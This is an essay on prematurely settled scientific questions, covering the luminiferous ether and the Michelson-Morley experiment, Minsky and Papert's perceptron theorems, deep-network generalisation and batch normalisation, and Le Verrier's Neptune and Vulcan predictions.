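A precise number is not evidence that the thing it describes exists. Maxwell calculated the ether's density from good measurements of sunlight and the speed of light, but he had to assume that a material ether was vibrating. Lodge pointed out that different ways of making his own estimate gave similar answers, but they all treated the electron as a piece of ether and used the same mass and size. Their agreement would have meant more if the methods had been independent. Maxwell's calculation of the speed of electromagnetic waves was much stronger evidence, because electrical and optical experiments could have given different speeds but gave the same one.

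### Looking for the ether wind

Alongside his "no doubt", Maxwell admitted that the state of the ether near the earth was "very far as yet from being settled by experiment". The earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so a stationary ether should stream past us like wind past a cyclist.

Astronomers had a reason to think that it does stay still. They have to tilt their telescopes slightly in the direction of the earth's motion to catch the light of a star, as someone walking through rain tilts an umbrella. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel explained this effect, called aberration, by supposing that the earth moves through a stationary ether. He added that a transparent body carries light along with it at a fraction

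1 − 1/n²

of its own speed, where n is the body's refractive index, a measure of how much it slows light. For water the fraction is about 44 per cent. Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed this partial dragging by sending light through a stream of water. George Stokes had a rival explanation, in which the earth drags the nearby ether along with it.

Maxwell looked for the ether wind himself. He passed light through a set of prisms in the direction of the earth's motion and sent it back, then turned the apparatus round and looked for a change. He found none at any time of year. But the test could not distinguish between the hypotheses, because Fresnel's dragging cancels every effect proportional to v/c, including the one Maxwell was looking for. This ratio, the earth's speed divided by the speed of light, is about one in ten thousand. Effects proportional to v²/c² remain, but they are only about one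 part in a hundred million. Maxwell thought that a change this small in the travel time of light would be "quite insensible".

Maxwell was right that nobody could time it. But a tiny difference between two light paths shifts the pattern of light and dark bands, or fringes, where the beams meet. In 1881 the American physicist Albert Michelson used this effect to answer Maxwell, building an instrument with two arms at right angles, each about 1.2 metres long. It was so sensitive that someone stamping on the pavement 100 metres away made the fringes vanish. Michelson expected the fringes to shift by about a tenth of their spacing as he turned the instrument, but he saw no such shift. In *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1881), he declared the hypothesis of a stationary ether "erroneous".

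Michelson had spoken too soon, because he had overlooked the effect of the ether wind on the beam travelling across it. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz showed that the correct prediction was only half as large as Michelson's, barely more than the experimental error. Michelson's conclusion later held up, but if he had stopped there, he would have closed the question on evidence that could not support it.

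### The experiment of 1887

Michelson repeated the test with the chemist Edward Morley. They mounted the mirrors on a stone slab 1.5 metres square, floated it on mercury so that it turned smoothly, and bounced the light back and forth to give each arm an effective length of 11 metres.

Suppose that an arm has length L and points into the wind. Light travels one way at c − v relative to the apparatus and the other way at c + v, so the round trip takes

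L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/c²).

The beam in the other arm has to travel slightly diagonally, because the mirror moves while the light is on its way. Its round trip takes about

(2L/c)(1 + v²/2c²).

The first beam therefore falls behind by a distance of Lv²/c². When the slab turns through 90 degrees, the arms swap roles and the other beam falls behind by the same amount. The total change is twice as large, and dividing it by the wavelength gives the expected shift in fringes:

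2Lv²/(λc²).

Eleven metres is about 20 million wavelengths of yellow light, and v²/c² is 10⁻⁸. The shift should have been 2 × 20,000,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.4 of a fringe.

Michelson and Morley let the slab turn once every six minutes and read the position of the fringes at 16 points around the circle. They did this at noon and in the early evening on several days in July. *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887) reports that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected one and probably less than a fortieth, or about 0.01 of a fringe. The limit on the speed is looser because the shift depends on the square of the speed. Any ether wind was certainly slower than a quarter of the earth's orbital speed and probably slower than a sixth.

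Michelson and Morley concluded that any relative motion between the earth and the ether must be small, "quite small enough entirely to refute Fresnel's explanation of aberration". They did not conclude that there was no ether. They suggested trying again on a mountain top, where the earth might drag the ether less. They also planned to repeat the measurement every three months, because the solar system's motion might by chance have cancelled the earth's own motion that July. Popular accounts often confuse rejecting a stationary ether with rejecting the ether altogether. MacTutor's *Thomson on "ether"*, a page from a history of mathematics website, presents Michelson's 1881 experiment as a claim that the ether did not exist, directly above a quotation in which he rejects only a stationary one.

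### Dragged ether and shrinking matter

The obvious response was that Stokes had been right and the earth carries the ether with it. But Lorentz had shown that Stokes's theory made two incompatible demands of the ether. It had to flow without swirling, in order to explain aberration, and it had to be at rest relative to the earth's surface everywhere.

Lodge tested directly whether moving matter drags the ether. He spun two large steel discs at high speed and sent beams of light in opposite directions through the gap between them. If the discs had dragged the ether, one beam would have gained on the other. He saw no sign of this and concluded that the ether picked up less than a five-hundredth of the discs' speed. He conceded that a body as large as the earth might behave differently. But his experiment and Fizeau's with moving water suggested that moving matter leaves most of the ether behind,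 while Michelson and Morley's result seemed to show that the earth carries most of it along.

George FitzGerald and Lorentz independently suggested a way out. Perhaps motion through the ether shortens an object along its direction of travel, from L to

L√(1 − v²/c²).

With this shorter length, light takes exactly as long to make the round trip along the arm that points into the wind as along the other arm, so the fringes stay where they are. The shrinkage is only about six centimetres across the whole earth, and no ruler could reveal it because the ruler would shrink too.

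Lorentz had a physical reason for proposing this contraction, so it was more than an excuse. In his theory, electric forces change when their sources move through the ether. If the forces that hold solid bodies together change in the same way, the bodies should shrink by the amount he proposed. Nobody had tested this assumption about the forces, but it was a definite claim about how matter behaves.

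Einstein (1905) instead postulated that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion, and that light travels through empty space at the same speed, whatever the motion of its source. For someone standing beside Michelson's slab, light then moves at the same speed along both arms, so there is no reason to expect a shift. He remarked that a "luminiferous ether" would prove "superfluous".

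### Two theories with the same predictions

Lorentz and Einstein used the same equations to convert measurements between observers in relative motion. If one observer assigns an event the position x and the time t, an observer moving at speed v along the same line assigns it

x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²/c²) and t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²).

Lorentz thought one of these observers might be truly at rest in the ether, while the other had shrunken rulers and slow clocks. Einstein regarded both sets of measurements as equally good. The fully developed theories differ only in how they interpret the equations, so they predict the same result for every experiment. No measurement could have proved Lorentz wrong about the ether, and he believed in it until he died in 1928, according to *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026).

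The case against his ether therefore had to rest on something other than a failed prediction. Janssen (2002) makes probably the best argument in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*. Maxwell's equations keep the same form under the conversion above, a property called Lorentz invariance. To explain why nobody could detect the earth's motion, Lorentz had to assume that the laws governing matter also have this property. His theory didn't explain why they should, so the match between fields and matter was a coincidence. In special relativity, Lorentz invariance is a property of space and time themselves, so every law has it for the same reason.

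Nobody has explained why space and time are like that, so a defender of Lorentz could reply that relativity only replaces one unexplained assumption with another. But a single assumption is better than a separate one for each kind of force. When physicists later studied the forces inside the atomic nucleus, they already knew from relativity what form the laws should take, whereas Lorentz would have had to extend his assumption to each new force.

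Dropping the ether also meant that physicists no longer had to solve problems that had occupied them for decades, though no experiment had settled them. Maxwell had asked whether the ether was continuous or made of molecules, and how it could hold countless tiny vortices that never ran down. He admitted that no theory of the ether's structure could account for these vortices. *Reconsidering Experiments* describes Einstein's strategy as partly a clever way of avoiding such unproductive questions.

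### The working and idle parts of a theory

A theory can succeed because of only some of its claims. A part of a theory is working if the theory's successful predictions depend on it, and idle if they can be derived without it. Maxwell's equations were the working part of the theory of light. One can use them to calculate the spacing of interference fringes or the speed of a radio wave without mentioning the ether. Maxwell came close to making this distinction himself. After writing down a formula for the light wave, he added that "we have determined nothing as to the nature of the process", which could be a displacement, a rotation or an electrical disturbance.

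A stationary ether implied a shift of 0.4 of a fringe, a risky prediction that failed. The ether became idle only as physicists modified it to save it. Once Lorentz had assumed that all matter changes in ways that mask its motion, being at rest in the ether no longer made a measurable difference. Such repairs are not always a mistake, because an assumption added to save a theory can turn out to be true. Lorentz's repair even kept the correct equations, but it meant that no experiment could count against the ether any longer.

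Some people could see this before 1905. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré treated the ether as a convenient hypothesis and expected that physicists would one day discard it as useless. He also recognised that applying two of Lorentz's conversions in a row gives another of the same kind. This means any uniformly moving observer can claim to be the one at rest in the ether. *The birth of special relativity* argues that this eliminated the ether in practice, though Poincaré kept it in principle. It also argues that Lorentz failed to see the same thing because he believed in a privileged state of rest. If so, an assumption that a theory doesn't need can still keep people from making a discovery.

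A wrong assumption can also help scientists discover a theory, even if it contributes nothing to the theory's predictions. Maxwell first reached his equations in the early 1860s by imagining the ether as a mass of spinning vortices. Once he had the equations, he no longer needed the vortices, but he might not have found the equations without them. Larry Laudan used cases like this one to attack the inference from a theory's success to its truth. Worrall (1994), in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, replied to him, and philosophers still argue over whether it is enough that the equations survived.

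Einstein brought back the word "ether" in a 1920 lecture on general relativity, his theory of gravity. *Comment on "Comment on Galina Weinstein's article entitled 'Convergences and Divergences'"* (2025) points out that he meant the field that describes the geometry of space and time, not a substance like Lorentz's ether, which one could be at rest in.

### Whether physicists closed the question too early

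Physicists never considered the question of how the ether moves settled. Maxwell looked for an ether wind with prisms, Michelson improved on his method, and Lodge built a machine that could spin nearly a ton of iron. But few of them treated the ether's existence as an open question. Lodge wrote in 1909 that few physicists would dissent from Maxwell's statement that there was "no doubt" about it.

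The closure was premature on that second question, because the evidence for waves did not bear on whether waves need a substance. Still, physicists had good reasons to assume one. The obvious theory without a medium was that light consists of particles, and it had already been rejected. It could not easily explain how two beams of light can combine to make darkness, and Michelson and Morley noted that it also had trouble with aberration, which stays the same when an astronomer fills the telescope with water. Until 1905 nobody had worked out a theory in which light was a wave without a material medium. A physicist who abandoned the ether in 1890 would have had only the same equations to calculate with.

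The error also did less damage than the one about ulcers. Doctors who were sure that acid caused ulcers had no reason to look for bacteria, so their belief went untested. Physicists' confidence in the ether led them to try to measure how fast it was moving past the Earth, which was the best test of the ether anyone had devised. A null result ruled out the version of the ether that most of them had accepted, though it could not distinguish an ether dragged along by the Earth from no ether at all.

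Maxwell would have been justified if he had written that light obeys a wave equation and that a material ether was the best available guess about why. He could have built the same theory and proposed the same experiments on that basis. By 1909 Lodge had less excuse for certainty, since Einstein had published a theory that made the correct predictions without an ether. Lorentz's position was easier to defend, because he accepted Einstein's mathematics and disagreed only about something that no experiment could decide.

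## Early neural networks and a theorem read too broadly

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved that a simple kind of neural network cannot recognise certain patterns unless it becomes impractically large. Many people in artificial intelligence concluded that neural networks of every kind were a dead end. As with the ether, the mathematics was sound but did not support the broader conclusion.

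### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The networks were perceptrons, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. His first machine, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 sensors in a square grid. Each of its 512 association units received signals from at most 40 sensors, and eight output units added up weighted signals from the association units. Only those weights could change. After a wrong answer, the machine adjusted them slightly to bring its output closer to the right answer. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights would sort the training pictures correctly, this procedure would find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

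Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented the perceptron to the press in July 1958. In the demonstration, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a computer simulating the machine correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A year later, Rosenblatt wrote that the machine was "capable of having original ideas".

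The perceptron's actual abilities were much more modest. It compared pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random on the left and right. Rosenblatt knew this, and in a 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems. He called two of them, separating a figure from its background and recognising spatial relations, the "most baffling impediments" to further progress.

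### A task that one unit cannot do

Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ could do this. The four possible inputs then require that

- 0 ≤ θ (both inputs off)
- w₁ > θ (only the first on)
- w₂ > θ (only the second on)
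- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ (both on).

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth line, so no such unit exists.

A single unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. The hidden unit takes both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit takes both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

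| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew all this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that networks with more layers can compute any such function. The difficulty was training them. Rosenblatt's procedure works because each adjustable weight feeds directly into an output whose correct value the trainer knows. Nobody had a general way to work out the correct output for a hidden unit.

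### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied which geometric patterns these machines can recognise. In their definition, a perceptron applies a set of yes-or-no tests φ₁ to φₙ to a picture X and answers yes if

α₁φ₁(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ,

where the α's are the adjustable weights. They had to restrict the tests, because a test that could look at the whole picture might do the entire job by itself. They therefore limited either the number of points that each test can look at or the width of the region that contains those points.

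One of their theorems is that no perceptron with the second restriction can tell whether a figure is in one piece. The proof needs only four figures. Each has three long horizontal bars, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is loose. Moving either link down connects all three bars, but moving both down leaves the top bar loose.

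Suppose the bars are so long that no single test covers both ends. Let T be the perceptron's total for the first figure minus the threshold. That figure is in two pieces, so T must be zero or less. Suppose moving the left link changes the total by a, and moving the right link changes it by b. The perceptron gets the two connected figures right only if T + a > 0 and T + b > 0. Since T is not positive, the first inequality means that a is positive, and adding a to the second gives T + a + b > 0. Each test covers at most one of the two changes, so T + a + b is the fourth figure's total minus the threshold. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. The argument is the same as the one for exclusive-or, with the two links as the inputs.

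The other restriction does not help much either. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up, some tests would have to depend on many hundreds of points each. The worst case is parity, deciding whether the number of black points is odd or even, where at least one test has to depend on every point.

### Where the theorem ends

These theorems still hold, but they say little about networks with hidden units that can each see the whole retina. Such a network can compute parity quite simply. For a retina of n points, take n hidden units and set their thresholds so that the first switches on if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. Give them output weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on in turn. If k points are black, the first k hidden units switch on and the total is

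1 − 1 + 1 − … (k terms),

which is 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even. The Mark 1's retina would need 400 of these units, fewer than the 512 association units it already had, although each would need ten times as many connections. Minsky and Papert listed networks of this type in their introduction under the name Gamba perceptrons.

Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion about networks with many layers in general. According to Yuxi Liu's notes on their book, *reading perceptron book*, its exact results end with chapter 12, and chapter 13 is mostly interpretation. In chapter 13, they wrote that they saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to many layers. They called it "an important research problem to elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might still discover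 a powerful learning theorem.

Minsky and Papert's judgement was wrong, but they had labelled it as a guess and asked others to test it. Later readers often leave that part out. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, quotes only the words about sterility and calls them "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". But Minsky and Papert did encourage a broad reading in other ways. In their introduction, they dismiss most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value".

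### Researchers who left before the book appeared

Two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks by about 1966, before the book was published. This does not fit very well with the usual story that the book drove people out of the field. Lehigh University's online exhibit *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, for example, credits the book's criticisms with "temporarily making neural networks an unpopular field of study".

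Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had spent years on networks with several trainable layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". They were having great success using a single trainable unit in antennas that cancel interference, and moved to that kind of work. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute, Nils Nilsson wrote in 1965 that no efficient rule existed for training every layer of a network. Funding for the institute's neural network project ran out the following year. The group hired one of Minsky's former students, who taught them a programming language for symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. They then built Shakey, a well-known mobile robot.

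The book therefore cannot have caused these departures, but its arguments may have contributed. Minsky had been quarrelling with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961. Minsky and Papert's *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) presented some of their joint work two years before the book. It is hard to say how much these arguments influenced the people who left, since those who had failed to train a second layer already had a good reason to leave.

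### How the official history formed

*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the rise of symbolic AI produced the "official history", in which Minsky and Papert showed that further progress on neural networks was impossible. As symbolic AI gained funding and authority, people came to treat a result about one kind of network as a refutation of neural networks in general.

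Funding did go mostly to symbolic AI. An official at the Office of Naval Research in the 1960s recalled that it could give 40,000 or 50,000 dollars at a time, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. The agency favoured symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt never obtained the larger sums he wanted. In a 1970 response to the book, his colleague David Block complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary handhold" as "the final structure". He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident the next year. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their own approach. By then it had few competitors, partly because funders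 had stopped supporting them.

Exaggeration alone does not explain why neural networks lost their funding and symbolic AI did not. Some accounts instead blame Rosenblatt's exaggerated claims, but symbolic AI had similar publicity. A 1970 *Life* magazine article about the robot Shakey quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. One of the robot's builders later recalled that the article had brought the group "a lot of notoriety".

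Olazaran's history is more convincing than the general theory behind it. He argues in his thesis that technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, so it cannot cause that ending. This rules out in advance an explanation that his own interviews support, which is that nobody could train networks with several layers at a time when symbolic programs were making progress. He also did his American interviews in 1989, when neural networks were back in favour and the researchers who had lost the argument had reason to stress how weak the case against them had been. Technical failure probably explains why able people left the field, and the success of symbolic AI explains why so many people later remembered the episode as a mathematical refutation.

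In his essay *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988), Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the book and that he and Minsky had partly wanted to stop money going to misleading applications. But he wrote that they had demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural networks, and that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons can do. He thought people in AI rejected any mechanism with limits because they were looking for one that would explain all intelligence. This is plausible, but Papert was writing after neural networks had become popular again. In a 1981 interview, before the revival, Minsky had said of the thousands of earlier papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those".

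As with Palmer's biopsies and stomach ulcers, one decisive publication makes a simpler story than a gradual loss of interest. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog warn that people who work in machine learning can unintentionally spread false claims about the field when they write popular histories of it.

### Whether more research would have paid off

A good defence of the people who gave up is that neural networks could not have done anything useful in 1969 anyway. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's work at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large perceptron would have been "pointless" with the technology of the time. He was probably right about practical applications.

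The defence is weaker on the research problem that Minsky and Papert had posed. Researchers lacked a training method, and the one that eventually worked was backpropagation. It uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much a small change to each weight, in any layer, would change the network's error. This requires units that respond smoothly, whereas those of the 1960s jumped from 0 to 1. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog remark that people now see backpropagation as a simple application of the chain rule, yet the field seems to have taken decades to realise how much it mattered.

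Papert describes an experiment from the revival in which a small network with hidden units learned exclusive-or in 2,232 training steps. He asks whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. Even at several hundred calculations per step, the run would have taken roughly a million calculations. The computer that simulated the perceptron in 1958 could do thousands per second, so it could have finished the run within minutes. Slow hardware delayed useful neural networks, but it did not prevent anyone from showing that a hidden layer can learn.

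Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group had reasonable grounds for moving on after years of failure. But the field as a whole had much less reason to consider the question of networks with many layers settled. It had a theorem about a different kind of network, a guess, and a record of failed attempts, and the research that might have tested the guess was inexpensive.

### Networks with more weights than examples

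By the mid-2010s, networks with many layers were the best programs for recognising images, and their success was hard to square with another body of theory. A model generalises well if it does about as well on new examples as on the ones it trained on. Statistical learning theory studies when we can count on this. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out its central result. Let H be the set of all models that a learning procedure could produce, and let the capacity of H measure how flexibly those models can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and there are enough training examples, then with high probability

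|error on the training examples − error on new examples| ≤ ε

for every model in H at once. In the standard bounds, ε is roughly √(d/m), where d is the capacity and m is the number of examples. The capacity of a neural network grows with the number of weights. Once d is larger than m, ε is greater than 1, and the bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

The theorem does not imply that a network with far more weights than examples will memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. Without a guarantee, the network might do badly on some possible kinds of data, but these need not include photographs of cats and ships. Many researchers read the theorem as implying it would do badly, and experience also supported them, since smaller statistical models often got worse at prediction when people added too many parameters.

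Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image networks were too small or too constrained to memorise. They took a standard collection of small images in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained the same networks with the same settings as before. The results below are for a network with about 1.6 million weights, more than 30 for each training image.

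| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new images | 85.8% | 9.8% |

The network could memorise 50,000 meaningless labels, yet it generalised well when the labels were real. Its size and training procedure were the same in both cases, so an explanation of the difference must also involve the data. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the images with random noise. A network trained on a much larger collection, of about a million randomly labelled images, reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy.

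The network generalised well even without regularisation, which means techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. The figures in the table are for training without two such techniques, a penalty on large weights and the use of randomly cropped copies of the images. Adding both raised accuracy on new images only from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent.

The random-label experiment also does not show that networks only memorise when the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can help a network with a later task, so the network must have learned something useful about the images. Under other conditions, the same training made the later task harder.

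### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as a model grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict, peaking at about the size where the model can just fit all its training examples. If the model keeps growing, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this curve double descent. Later that year Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found it in modern deep networks, and also found that near the peak more training data could make a network worse. The textbook account was right about models smaller than the peak size, but people had extended it to sizes where few had checked. Marco Loog and colleagues later pointed out that researchers had already seen such a peak in simple models around 1990.

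The reason is easiest to see in linear models, which add up weighted inputs. At the peak, typically only one set of weights fits the training examples exactly, and it has to reproduce every error in the data, often with very large weights. With more weights than examples, many sets fit exactly. If the usual training method starts with all weights at zero, it finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, whose predictions tend to vary less wildly between the examples. Zhang and colleagues discussed this effect but thought it did not explain why some network designs generalise better than others.

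Mathematicians have since proved when some linear models can fit noisy data perfectly without harm. Researchers have not reached comparable agreement about deep networks. In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued that deep networks are less mysterious than people think, because some older theorems give useful bounds for very large models if the trained model is simple enough to describe briefly. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas many recent explanations rely on a property of the individual trained model, such as small weights. Calling this property "simplicity" makes it sound as if the old theorems apply, but in their view no theorem connects it to good generalisation.

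Wilson has a point, since some theorems do give tighter bounds for models with shorter descriptions. These theorems hold for any scheme for describing models that is fixed in advance, but the bounds are useful only if the scheme happens to suit the data. The theorems do not explain why the schemes that favour trained networks should suit photographs or text, which remains an empirical question.

### Batch normalisation

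In a third case, researchers had a method that plainly worked and a wrong or at least unnecessary explanation of why. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation in 2015. During training, it takes the values x that a unit produces over a small batch of examples and replaces each with

γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch, and the network learns γ and β. With it, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with true labels, removing it from the network in the table lowered accuracy on new images from 85.8 to 82 per cent.

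Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each layer has to keep adjusting during training because the distribution of its inputs changes as the layers before it learn. They called this change internal covariate shift, and thought that batch normalisation sped up training by reducing it. The explanation was plausible and soon became standard, but faster training was no evidence that a reduction in internal covariate shift had caused it.

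In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested whether batch normalisation works by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. After each normalisation step they added random noise whose mean and spread changed at every training step, which made those inputs shift even more than in a network without batch normalisation. If stable inputs explained the method's benefit, the noise should have removed most of it. But the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than one without it. The researchers proposed instead that the method makes the network's error change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps.

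## Which warning signs could have been seen at the time

In 2015 a reader of Ioffe and Szegedy's paper could have asked whether anyone had tested their explanation of batch normalisation separately from the method itself. Nobody needed to know what the MIT researchers would find three years later in order to ask. A warning sign has to be like that. It is a feature of a field's evidence or conduct that an observer can check at the time, and that is more common when closure is premature. The histories of ulcers, the ether and neural networks suggest seven:

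1. Nobody has run a discriminating test against a serious rival. Doctors lowered stomach acid for decades before anyone published a trial of killing the bacteria.
2. Nobody has checked the instrument on a case where the answer is known, a check that would have exposed the trouble with Palmer's stain.
3. People cite a practical success as proof of the mechanism, although a rival would predict the same success, as doctors did when acid-suppressing drugs healed ulcers.
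4. People apply a result to cases outside the conditions under which anyone proved or tested it, as readers of *Perceptrons* did with networks of many layers.
5. Defenders of a theory explain a misfit by adding an assumption that has not passed a test of its own, such as the contraction of objects moving through the ether.
6. A rival disappears from the literature although nobody has refuted it, as the bacterial hypothesis had by the 1940s.
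7. The wording claims more than the method can show, as when Maxwell wrote that there was "no doubt" about a material ether.

Some of these signs take judgement to recognise. An observer has to decide which rival explanations are serious, and someone who knows the outcome will be tempted to pick the one that won. A fairer standard is to count a rival as serious if it fits the evidence available at the time and researchers could test it with existing methods.

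### Signs that appear when a field is right

All seven warning signs have false alarms, cases in which the sign was present but the answer was true. Closure may still have been premature in those cases, but to judge how likely an answer is to be wrong, we need to know how often the signs accompany true answers too.

Several warning signs come from the long argument over whether atoms and molecules exist. Microscopic grains in a liquid jiggle, which is called Brownian motion, and by the 1870s a few scientists attributed this to collisions with molecules. The Swiss biologist Karl von Nägeli objected that a grain is hundreds of millions of times heavier than a molecule, and that impacts from all sides should cancel out. He suspected attractive or repulsive forces instead. In 1888 the French physicist Louis-Georges Gouy showed that the motion never stops and does not depend on what the grains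 are made of. According to *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007), the French physicist Jean Perrin later wrote that Gouy's work had left no other imaginable cause than molecular impacts. Yet nobody had calculated how far these impacts should move a grain, so there was no numerical prediction to test. A physicist who considered the matter settled in 1888 would have been right, even though no experiment had yet distinguished molecular impacts from other possible causes.

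Chemists drew up hundreds of thousands of structural formulae, diagrams of how atoms join in a molecule, and used them successfully to predict how substances behave. Perrin (1926) said in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, that every formula could be counted as an argument for atoms, but that the formulae would be the same if all atoms were a thousand times smaller, or infinitely small, in which case matter would be continuous. The chemists were right about atoms, although their practical success did not prove it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes a case from the 1690s in which a correct answer came with a faulty explanation. Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three outcomes in a dice problem was most likely, but his explanation would have produced wrong answers for slightly different problems.

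Perrin applied a law about gases to grains large enough to see under a microscope, far outside its known range, and it held. Michelson and Morley could not test their instrument on an ether wind of known speed, because none was available, but later work upheld their null result. Physicists dropped Lorentz's ether although none of its predictions had failed, and they have managed well without it. As for exaggerated wording, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, quotes James Watson's remark that a DNA model "this pretty just had to exist". Prettiness is no evidence that a molecule has a particular shape, but DNA does have the shape Watson and Francis Crick proposed.

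### Neptune and Vulcan

Added assumptions are the hardest warning sign to interpret, because theories sometimes need them. Twice in the nineteenth century, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier studied a planet that strayed from the path Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Both times he assumed that another planet, which nobody had identified, was pulling it off course.

Uranus was the first planet to stray from its predicted position, drifting by about 2 arcseconds a year. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) According to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), Le Verrier regarded changing Newton's theory as a last resort. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in September 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. But he put the planet about a fifth too far from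 the sun and gave it roughly twice its true mass, according to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019).

Mercury was the other planet that strayed from its predicted orbit. The point of its orbit closest to the sun slowly moves around the sun, and in 1859 Le Verrier found that it moved 38 arcseconds per century more than the known planets could explain. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* gives a better figure, from 1882, of about 43. Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which became known as Vulcan. People reported seeing such planets, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a list, compiled in 1879, of real or supposed sightings between 1761 and 1865 of unknown bodies crossing the sun. Le Verrier admitted that one reported object was too light to account for Mercury's motion, but he went on believing in Vulcan. In 1915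 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the motion without an extra planet.

When Le Verrier proposed Neptune and Vulcan, the two assumptions looked much alike. Each saved Newton's theory by explaining an orbit that didn't seem to fit it, and that misfit was the main evidence for the planet. The case for Vulcan was arguably stronger, because the same reasoning had already succeeded with Neptune. Astronomers could distinguish the two only by looking for the planets, a test separate from the misfit. They found Neptune as soon as they searched near the predicted place, but decades of searching never confirmed Vulcan.

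A theory can be wrong even when astronomers find something where it predicted. Small irregularities remained in the orbit of Uranus, and the American astronomer Percival Lowell attributed them to a "Planet X" of about seven times the earth's mass. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto roughly where Planet X should have been, and astronomers at first took it for Lowell's planet. But Pluto has only about 1/3,200 of the mass required. The irregularities were spurious, and disappeared when astronomers corrected their figure for Neptune's mass by half a per cent.

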